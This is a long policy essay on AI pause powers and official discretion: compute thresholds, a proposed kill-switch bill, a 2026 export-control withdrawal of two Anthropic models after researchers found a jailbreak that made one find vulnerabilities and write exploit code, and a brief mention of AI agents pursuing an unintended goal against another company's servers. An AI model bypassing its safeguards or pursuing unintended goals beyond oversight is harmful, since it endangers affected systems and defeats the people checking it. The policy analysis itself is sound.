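If AI companies need someone to make their rivals stop, the obvious candidate is a government. Many critics of a pause worry about the discretion this would give officials, meaning the freedom to decide cases that no rule settles.

A pause law gives officials less discretion when it sets a measurable limit than when it relies on their judgment of risk. If the law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, two officials with opposite opinions of a company must add up the same chips and hours, and they will get the same answer. If the law instead lets the government stop any model that presents an "unacceptable risk", the official who likes the company can accept the risk described in a test report while the other rejects it, and a court would struggle to say that either had broken the law.

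Proposals often mix rules with discretion. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a rule, a compute threshold, to decide which models must be tested. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. This list narrows officials' discretion, since they could not block a model for putting people out of work, but they would still decide how much risk is too much.

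Even a numerical rule leaves some discretion to whoever chooses the number. A committee that wanted to hurt one company could set the limit just below the size of that company's next training run. But it would have to do so openly and in advance, and the limit would also bind every other company planning a run of that size.

### Why a pause tends towards discretion

Legislators can write a precise rule only if they know what they are guarding against. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says this uncertainty is why Anthropic at first supported only laws that made companies disclose their tests and safety procedures. A legislature that doesn't want to wait can pass a broad standard and let officials apply it to dangers that nobody has yet described.

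Fixed numbers also go out of date. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems after certain incidents. This is not quite a pause, because it would stop the use of finished models rather than the training of new ones, but setting its threshold raised the same problem. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of compute at current cloud prices. When those prices fall, $100 million buys more compute, so the amount of compute a system can use before the bill covers it rises automatically.

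Suppose compute prices halve over two years, and better algorithms each year triple what developers get from a unit of compute. A developer just under the limit could then use 18 times as much effective compute as two years earlier (2 × 3 × 3). The bill would have the department revise its definitions every year, which could correct this. But the department could also consider "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant", so the limit would depend partly on officials' judgement.

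The evidence behind a pause will often be secret, and people who can't see it can't tell a well-founded decision from a pretext. Secrecy is sometimes justified. A published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might give attackers ideas, and companies could train their models to pass it. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath describes an executive order on AI from June 2026 under which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The details of its method are classified.

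### Do pause powers have to rest on vague standards?

The full objection has four premises: pause authority must rest on vague standards; the officials who apply those standards have their own interests; a company whose models those officials can stop will comply with demands unrelated to safety; and courts will not protect the company, because they defer to the government on national security.

Strictly speaking, the first premise is false, since a ban on new data centres or a halt to all training would not require anyone to judge how dangerous a model was. But these are the bluntest designs, and some of their supporters hope to replace them. Lifland and colleagues call the cap on assessed risk their "best guess as to the ideal regulatory regime", but concede that it is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence". Their plan would start with a simple halt and move towards the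 cap, so it would give officials more discretion over time, perhaps under a president whom its supporters trusted less.

An official might block a safe model out of malice, because its maker had criticised the president, or out of incompetence, after misreading a test. An official who misreads a test may also approve a dangerous model.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) makes a similar complaint about kill switches, which are legal and technical means of shutting down an AI system. It argues that lawmakers want them but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

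Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide what to shut off, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their consent. The Act is less definite about what the secretary could shut off. It might be one user's account or a whole model, provided that the action was "proportionate".

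Some of the bill's triggers for a shutdown are definite and others are vague. The secretary could act if a model's unintended behaviour had killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. The secretary could also act after a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition might include a chatbot that keeps steering customers towards the wrong product.

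The attack on Hugging Face shows why a drafter might still want a vague trigger. It killed nobody and did little economic damage, so the definite trigger would not have covered it. The vague one might have, because OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that the company had not intended. But the bill excludes structured testing, and the attack began in a test and ended on another company's servers, so a secretary could have defended either applying the vague trigger or not applying it.

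An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the bill gives CISA "far too much discretion" to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk, and that it uses revenue and compute as measures of risk. Both criticisms may be fair, but fixing one problem tends to make the other worse. Compute and revenue are crude measures that officials can't easily manipulate, and a better measure of danger would probably require more judgement.

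### How a threat works without an order

The second premise is easy to accept. Officials want promotion, re-election or a good job afterwards, and some bear grudges. They may also stop a model because doing so is popular, and a president might win votes that way whether or not the model was dangerous. Frazier and Klaassen cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

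Governments are also customers of AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that the Pentagon attacked Anthropic earlier in 2026 for trying to limit military uses of its technology, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A government that could also block Anthropic's next model would have a strong bargaining position in such a dispute.

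Suppose that a model earns its developer $10 million a day. An official asks the company to drop its limits on surveillance and hints that he might otherwise find the model unsafe. Looking only at the money, the company should give in if the demand costs it less than

(probability that the official carries out the threat) × (daily loss) × (days until a court lifts the order).

The table uses invented probabilities to show the most expensive demand the company would accept. A clear standard makes the threat less credible, because the official can't easily claim the company has broken it.

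| | Court lifts the order after 60 days | Court lifts the order after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague standard, 5% chance of an order** | $30 million | $3.5 million |
| **Clear standard, 0.5% chance of an order** | $3 million | $0.35 million |

If the standard for ordering a pause is vague and the courts are slow, an official could extract a concession worth $30 million from a company by threatening a pause he would probably never have ordered. If the company gives in, it has no order to appeal. A researcher who later counted the government's pauses would find none and might conclude that officials had used the power sparingly.

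The calculation leaves out a company's reasons to resist, such as the fear that giving in will invite more demands. Anthropic resisted in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's account that the administration had tried to get the company to pause its latest releases "but was unsuccessful". The government then restricted the models by formal order. The stated reason for the request was security, so it does not show that officials make unrelated demands. But other companies saw what happened after Anthropic refused, and may take the next request more seriously.

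Such powers can do some economic harm even if officials never abuse them, because they can put customers off. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order made developers and their customers worry about the government's willingness to intervene. The CyberScoop article questions whether any foreign government would want to run American AI agents if Washington could make their developer switch them off. A hospital might have the same concern and buy a less capable product.

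### Speech and chokepoints

Officials with pause powers might demand changes to what AI models tell their users. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. An official who dislikes how a chatbot answers questions about the president could threaten to declare the model unsafe on unrelated grounds. If the company quietly changed the answers, millions of people would read the new ones, and most would never know why they had changed.

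American courts are generally hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens. It is unclear how far their protection of speech extends to AI models, and that protection does little for a company that gives in before a court hears the case.

Londoño, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants clear rules for the government. In the Washington Examiner in May, Londoño had also urged the Trump administration to avoid "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". These positions are consistent if the government should have little power over AI. They are harder to combine for someone who thinks a pause may be necessary, because a pause without rigid rules depends on officials' judgement.

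Heath worries that some companies may like this arrangement. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for a powerful state's ability to control others' access to a crucial part of an economic or information network. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by using such chokepoints to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. His example is the Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal money in return for new obligations. The agreement was formally voluntary, but the government backed it with explicit and implicit threats over funding and visas.

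Heath sees something similar in the June executive order on AI. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. In his reading, the White House and a few companies could keep a powerful model within their own circle indefinitely. Large companies that are confident of their access to the president may gain more from influencing how he uses his discretion than from a comprehensive law.

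If Heath is right, threats are only part of why companies comply, because officials can also offer favours. But he describes what an ambitious reading of the order would permit, and he accepts that the order may have no effect. The order is also explicitly voluntary, whereas an official who could block models by law would have much more to bargain with.

### Would courts stop an abuse?

The fourth premise is only partly right. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government about whether a danger is real, especially when the evidence is classified. They are more willing to ask whether the law gives an official the power they are using. Heath expects that courts would immediately block any attempt to license AI models without a plausible basis in statute.

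Scholars disagree about whether the June order against Anthropic had a legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible, though he calls the government's letter "standardless". A blog essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions whether export-control law covers mere access to a model. The company's best argument in a court challenge is that the government lacked the power to issue the order, because a judge can decide that without assessing secret evidence about the danger.

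A company also needs a ruling quickly because, as Rozenshtein explains, the Commerce Department can impose an export-licence requirement immediately by letter, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. The department does not have to publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely partly on Anthropic's description of the June order because the government had not disclosed it.

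The Kill Switch Act would provide more of a procedure. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to decide. If the secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed, so a company that ignored an order for a week while it waited for an answer could owe $140 million. A company could ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Companies release new models every few months, so a company that won after half a year might recover a model that few customers still wanted.

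The second of the four premises is clearly true, and the other three hold under some designs but not others. The critic's objection can succeed even if all four hold at once only occasionally. In the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers, even a 0.45% chance of serious abuse was enough to make a weak pause not worth having. But most misuse of a pause authority would be much pettier than that, such as giving a contract to an official's friend.

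### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Governments already decide whether drugs and aircraft are safe enough to sell, and government supervisors work alongside employees inside some banks. Amodei would model AI regulation on bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. These regulators often have to use their judgement, and democracies have tolerated them for decades, so critics of pause powers have to explain why AI is different.

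There are several reasons to think that officials could abuse a power to pause AI development more easily than they can abuse drug or aviation rules. Drug and aircraft regulators have established trials and engineering tests, but there is no agreed method for showing that a highly capable AI model is safe. Officials would also have more leverage over an AI company, which may earn most of its money from one or two models, than over a large drug company, which can usually sell its other products if one is blocked. And because AI models discuss politics, officials have more reason to use AI rules to control speech than they do aviation rules.

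Approval also protects a company only if officials need a good reason to withdraw it. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that the government reviewed and cleared one of Anthropic's models before launch, then disabled it while the company was in court with the same administration over a separate dispute.

Familiar regulators can be too cautious even when nobody abuses their powers. Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates either don't work or aren't safe. His complaint is about excessive caution, not officials extorting favours. The comparison with drug regulation is some evidence that a country can give regulators wide powers without constant political abuse, but it also suggests that an AI regulator might keep models off the market for too long.

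### What officials do without a law

Supporters of a pause authority reply that the government already has one in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without a proper statute, officials can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", such as export controls and declaring a company a risk to the supply chain. Rasser (2026) similarly argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government resorts to blunt tools, including "closed-door pressure", because the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models.

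A commentator in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace such improvisation with meaningful standards and a defined process. Rep. Lieu's office likewise says the Kill Switch Act would give the government "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

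This is a strong criticism of the present system. An improvised order can have all the faults critics expect of a pause authority, since it may be vague, secret and in force before anyone can object. Opponents of a new law therefore can't assume defeating it would leave AI companies free from government pressure.

But some statutes would make matters worse. At present, a company can argue that an official has no power to stop its model. A law that granted the power in broad terms would remove that defence, and if its standards were vague, the company would get little in return. Officials would also keep their old powers unless the law restricted them. The June order came after a tester found a way around a model's safeguards, which would probably not count as an incident under the Kill Switch Act, so even with the act in force, officials would probably have used export controls.

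The danger that governments will improvise is therefore a good reason for a law that defines the grounds for a pause narrowly and prevents officials from going around it, but not for one that adds another vague power to those the government already has.

### Government power and company power

Leaving AI companies alone also affects who has power. Heath argues that no market is free of regulation, so people should ask how each scheme distributes power between the state and private companies.

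At present, a vengeful president can do much more harm to a citizen than the vengeful chief executive of an AI company can. A government has police, prisons and an army, and most people can't easily leave the country to escape it. An AI company has none of those means of coercion, and its customers can go elsewhere. But voters, judges and a constitution limit what a government may do, while the public did not elect an AI company's managers, and outsiders have difficulty finding out what they are doing.

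Much more capable AI could change that. Amodei warns that advanced AI could bring so much power so quickly that dangerous actors, including governments, might seize control by surprise. A fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and AI surveillance could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. A company with a large enough lead might also escape democratic control. If these dangers are realistic, the risk of giving officials too much discretion has to be weighed against the risk of letting one company or government agency get far ahead of everyone else.

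A pause does not necessarily reduce this second risk. If officials block a model's public release but let the developer keep using it internally, the developer's managers have a more powerful tool than anyone outside. If the government also has access, as it would for a time under the June order, a few officials and executives share an advantage over everyone else. A halt to training avoids this because nobody gets the stronger model. Amodei's November principles would let the government stop training and internal use as well as release, but an official could choose to stop only the release. People who support a pause because they fear concentrated power should therefore prefer limits on development to a power that officials can use to block only public releases.

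Companies and governments can also restrain each other. For example, Anthropic tried to keep its models out of domestic surveillance, which was a private limit on what the state could do with AI. An official with broad power to block models could pressure the company into dropping that limit, but without regulation the company could drop it whenever it liked.

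## How the US government restricted AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a third, although Congress had passed no law on pausing AI. The episode is the best evidence so far on whether officials given the power to pause AI would use it vaguely, secretly or against companies they dislike.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

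Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. In March, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models. The label is normally used when an enemy might sabotage a supplier's products, but this dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic would do business. As Rasser recounts, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer work with his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, accused Amodei on social media of lying and of having "a god-complex".

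The label threatened Anthropic's sales but left its models on the market. It doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite in June, because a different department made that decision and gave a different reason. But officials who publicly insult a chief executive can't expect people to assume good faith when the government next acts against his company. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his argument doesn't depend on it.

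### The executive order of 2 June

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new AI models before release, much as it vets drugs. Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so after David Sacks raised concerns.

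Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), an essay by Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University in Just Security, notes that the revision cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any mandatory licence.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites the Constitution and the laws in general as its authority, but no particular statute. Its stated reason is that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings "new national security considerations". Its tests cover only models' cybersecurity capabilities. Participating developers may help officials choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model.

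The new clause, section 3(c), states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. This only stops officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licence, because section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government. Both provisions are standard in executive orders, so they were not necessarily meant to undercut section 3(c). But they meant that an official could comply with the whole order and still demand a licence under export law, as the commerce secretary did ten days later.

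In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, though by then declining seemed risky.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

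Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei.

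His letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set his computer to send Fable a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm, and a minute later he got an error message. Anthropic had less than five hours' notice, and its customers had even less.

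The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Bloomberg made the letter public four days later.

Lutnick's department had used an "is informed" notice, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs an export licence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak. One rule the letter cited concerns exports for military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, so a school in Norway could lose access. The letter also cited a provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits the government's concern better.

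Even under that provision, the department would have to show that answering a foreigner's prompt exports something. Fable's users see its replies but not its weights, the internal numbers that make it work. The department might respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its replies. The Harvard essay argues that this is probably not enough. When a foreigner in the United States receives a finished computer program, the export rules don't count that as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the code from the program with a lot of work.

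Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, brought the first legal challenge on 23 June, arguing that Congress had not clearly authorised the executive branch to regulate AI in this way. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. On 30 June, a week after Legion sued and 18 days after the controls were imposed, it lifted them for both models. Fable returned to the public the next day.

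To get its best product back, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant amount of compute. Anthropic describes these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, but it was in a poor position to refuse. The promises all concern testing and security, and none resembles the unrelated favours that critics of pause powers fear, such as dropping the limits on military use.

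### Was the danger real?

The government had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and a large technology company had reported a way past them. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company's report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos. Officials could not immediately tell how extensive the jailbreak was, and by one official's account they had already asked Anthropic to pause its releases, without success.

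Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed no abilities that other models lacked. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of them. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so if Anthropic is right, keeping Fable from China would not have denied China this ability.

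Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could repeat its comparison fairly easily. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

A short emergency stop can make sense even when the evidence is thin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing Fable cost Anthropic and its customers $10 million a day, that officials needed three days to check Amazon's report, and that a serious jailbreak would have let attackers do $5 billion of damage in that time. Stopping the model for three days would cost $30 million, which would be worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak was serious exceeded 0.6%. The other 15 days would cost $150 million. If the check had shown that weaker models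 could do the same things, officials would need a better reason to continue the stop past the third day.

The remedy was also strange for this kind of danger. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a security researcher in Canada could not. Officials presumably chose this dividing line because it is the one export law provides.

Anthropic's strongest argument was that nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release new frontier models. If officials enforced this standard selectively, they could choose which company to stop, since every company would be in breach.

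A better standard is possible, at least for hacking. Just after Trump signed the executive order, Olaizola Rosenblat argued that regulators can measure danger most objectively in cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a real vulnerability or doesn't. In her view, the order had created most of what a workable system needs, and its main flaw was that companies could opt out. A voluntary scheme can't bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates at first and later changes its mind.

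The dispute over Fable partly supports her argument. The two sides could have settled much of it by giving the same prompts to other models and comparing the results. But the order's benchmark would measure what a model can do, whereas the Commerce Department acted on a report about how well a model's safeguards worked. Someone would still have to decide how serious a safeguard failure must be before the government intervenes.

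Anthropic, Amazon and other companies have begun to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find out about it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A regulator could use such a scale to limit its own discretion, but would be wise not to let the companies set the passing score.

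### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI restricted the release under pressure from the administration.

The limit looks much like the executive order's scheme, in which officials and developers select trusted partners for early access so that defenders can prepare. OpenAI may have thought this sensible for a powerful new model. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it would have taken a government request more seriously than it did in May.

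Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had argued when Trump signed the order that its voluntary tests were really a compulsory system of approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. The administration had promised light regulation but was now restricting models without saying what companies had to do. Ball complained that nobody knew the requirements for approval. Even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

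The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. More than two months later, it was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

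Conner calls the system de facto licensing, meaning that companies need official approval to release a model although no statute requires it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses the same term and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A company could test this claim only by releasing a powerful model without offering it for review, and few would want to do so after June.

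The tests may need to stay secret, but companies need to know how long a review takes and how to contest a decision, and attackers would learn little from that information.

The table compares the four measures.

| Measure | Legal form | Who decided | What a company could challenge | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Presidential order setting up voluntary reviews | Trump | Very little, because the order creates no enforceable rights | It has no end date |
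| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export-licence requirement | The Commerce Department | The department's legal authority | The department lifted it on 30 June |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government pressure | OpenAI, after talks with officials | Nothing, if officials only made a request | OpenAI described it as the first stage of the launch |
| Framework, August | Unpublished voluntary framework | Agencies named in the executive order | Hard to tell while the text is secret | It was still secret in October |

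The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos did the most damage, but it was also the easiest measure to challenge, because it was ordered in a signed letter that cited the laws behind it. A customer challenged it in court within 11 days. The limit on GPT-5.6 was milder but harder to challenge, because neither OpenAI's customers nor a judge had an order to examine.

### Did the government single out Anthropic?

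In June, several people thought the government was using security as a pretext. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian think tank, said the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull models off the world market late on a Friday to satisfy certain officials. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was concerned about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked.

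Later events make it less likely that the administration was simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. Less than two weeks after Thierer spoke, the administration restricted OpenAI's new models too. Officials also let Anthropic's models return within three weeks, which would be surprising if they wanted to crush the company. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic had to recall a product that people already relied on. Officials may have treated the two companies differently because they liked one better, or because Anthropic had refused to delay and its models were already on the market.

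Ball's account of an improvised and opaque system therefore fits the evidence better than Thierer's suspicion that Anthropic was the target. But Thierer's worry about what such a power makes possible could be justified even if he is wrong about the motive. Secrecy also hurts honest officials, who can't clear themselves of suspicion without written reasons or a published standard.

Rasser also complains that a private report to a cabinet secretary from a competitor, Amazon, set off the affair. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it also sells access to Anthropic's through its cloud service and was working with Anthropic on cyber defence, so it had business reasons both to want Fable available and to want a rival weakened. Its motives would have mattered much less if someone independent had checked its report.

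### What this means for a power to pause

The June order allowed Anthropic to keep training new models throughout the 18 days, so it was not a pause on frontier AI development. It affected research a little, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using the two models. When AI does much of the work of building the next model, limiting who may use the current one also mildly limits development.

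A halt to training would also hurt different people. Legion suffered because it had built its business on a model that suddenly became unavailable. It could have kept using that model if the government had instead stopped Anthropic from training a successor. Supporters of a pause can fairly say that limits on development spare customers this kind of disruption. But the developer would still lose money while it waited, so officials would keep much of their leverage over it.

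The case is strong evidence about powers to block particular models, but weak evidence about simple numerical limits. Amodei's proposal that the government block models with an unacceptable risk would require the same kind of judgement that the Commerce Department made in June, when it published no reasons and had no independent check. A fixed limit on the compute in a training run would not require anyone to decide how serious a jailbreak was, so Amazon's report would have been irrelevant.

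Both sides of the debate can cite the fact that the government did all this without a pause statute. To a critic, it shows how officials behave when their legal authority is doubtful. They stretched a rule about military intelligence to cover nearly all foreigners, ten days after the president had denied any intention of licensing AI. Under a statute against "unsafe" models, they would not have needed to stretch a rule, and Legion would have lost its best argument. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had predicted that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

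A supporter can answer that the choke point appeared anyway. The institute had recommended that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. Anthropic had done much the same with Fable, and the government still withdrew the model three days after release. Officials used a tool that didn't require them to publish their reasons or set a deadline, and Congress could require both by law.

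These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because critics are picturing a vague statute and supporters a precise one. Supporters still have to explain how a statute would prevent another case like GPT-5.6. Congress can restrict the use of export controls and require written findings before officials give a company an order, but it would find it much harder to stop an official from phoning a company with a request, or the company from agreeing.

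## The objection that a pause protects the leading companies

An AI company may welcome a restriction that hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company itself. Critics suspect that the AI companies that asked Washington for limits in 2026 had this motive, since most of them were leading the field or close to it.

### Stigler's regulators and Yandle's bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it works mainly for their benefit. His explanation is that companies have more reason than their customers to try to influence regulation. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each company gains $200 million, which makes lobbyists worth hiring, while each customer loses $10 and has little reason to read the bill.

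Established companies often want the government to keep newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. But he also thought regulation had drawbacks for the largest companies. It takes time and paperwork, gives small companies more influence than their sales would, and gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's decisions.

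Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added an account of how such rules win public support. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal drink all day without legal competition. The Baptists make the public case, so politicians can please the bootleggers without mentioning them.

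The two groups both want a law but care about different parts of it. A standard example is the American clean-air law of 1977, which led regulators to require smoke-cleaning equipment even at new power plants that burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a law against pollution, and producers of high-sulphur coal kept customers who might otherwise have switched to low-sulphur coal.

The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory says that a regulation often draws support both from people who favor it on moral grounds and from businesses that profit from it. In this debate, people who fear an AI catastrophe are the Baptists, and critics cast Anthropic as the bootlegger. The theory doesn't require anyone to be lying, because a company can believe in the danger and still prefer the version of a rule that suits it.

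### Who would gain from a freeze, a compute limit or an audit rule

Pause proposals differ a great deal in whom they would help. Among four imaginary companies, the leader has annual revenue of $50 billion, a close follower has $5 billion, a publisher of open models (which anybody can download and modify) has $200 million, and a start-up has $20 million.

| Rule | Leader | Close follower | Start-up | Publisher of open models |
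|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze each company's models at their current level | Keeps its lead | Cannot catch up | Cannot catch up unless exempt | Cannot release a better model |
| Let nobody go beyond today's best model | Loses its lead over time | Catches up | Can catch up if it finds the money | Can catch up |
| Limit every training run to the same amount of compute | Cannot put all its chips into one run | Gains ground | Notices little | Gains ground unless the regulator lowers the limit |
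| Require an audit that costs $50 million a year | Pays 0.1% of its revenue | Pays 1% | Cannot pay | Pays 25% |

People call the first two rules a "freeze", though the rules have opposite effects on the leader. Under the first, the leader keeps the best product and no longer has to spend billions on a better one. Under the second, its competitors eventually offer equally good models and it has to cut its prices. The temporary halt that Lifland and colleagues propose is closer to the first, because every company it covered would have to stop improving its models.

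Whether a compute limit protects the leading company also depends on its form. If the leader has a million chips and the follower 250,000, a fixed ceiling on training runs takes away much of the leader's advantage. A rule that lets each company use 5% of its chips for research leaves them with 50,000 and 12,500, so the leader still has four times as many. A moratorium on new data centres would favour the leader even more, because the leader would keep its million chips while a newcomer could not build a data centre to house its own.

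Audit rules fit Stigler's theory best, because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. Legislators can exempt small companies, but a company that outgrows the exemption then faces the full cost at once.

Safeguard requirements are also harder for publishers of open models to meet. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block a dangerous request or withdraw the model, but the publisher of an open model can't recall downloaded copies, and users can often train the safeguards away. A rule that requires strong safeguards above some level of capability could therefore stop open models while allowing equally capable closed ones. That would help the leading companies, though open models may in fact be riskier.

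According to Parekh, Amodei was still considering a limit on compute for capabilities research in September, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Such thresholds also let a company with many chips and a large safety staff make full use of both.

### Sacks, Cato and Karpf

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

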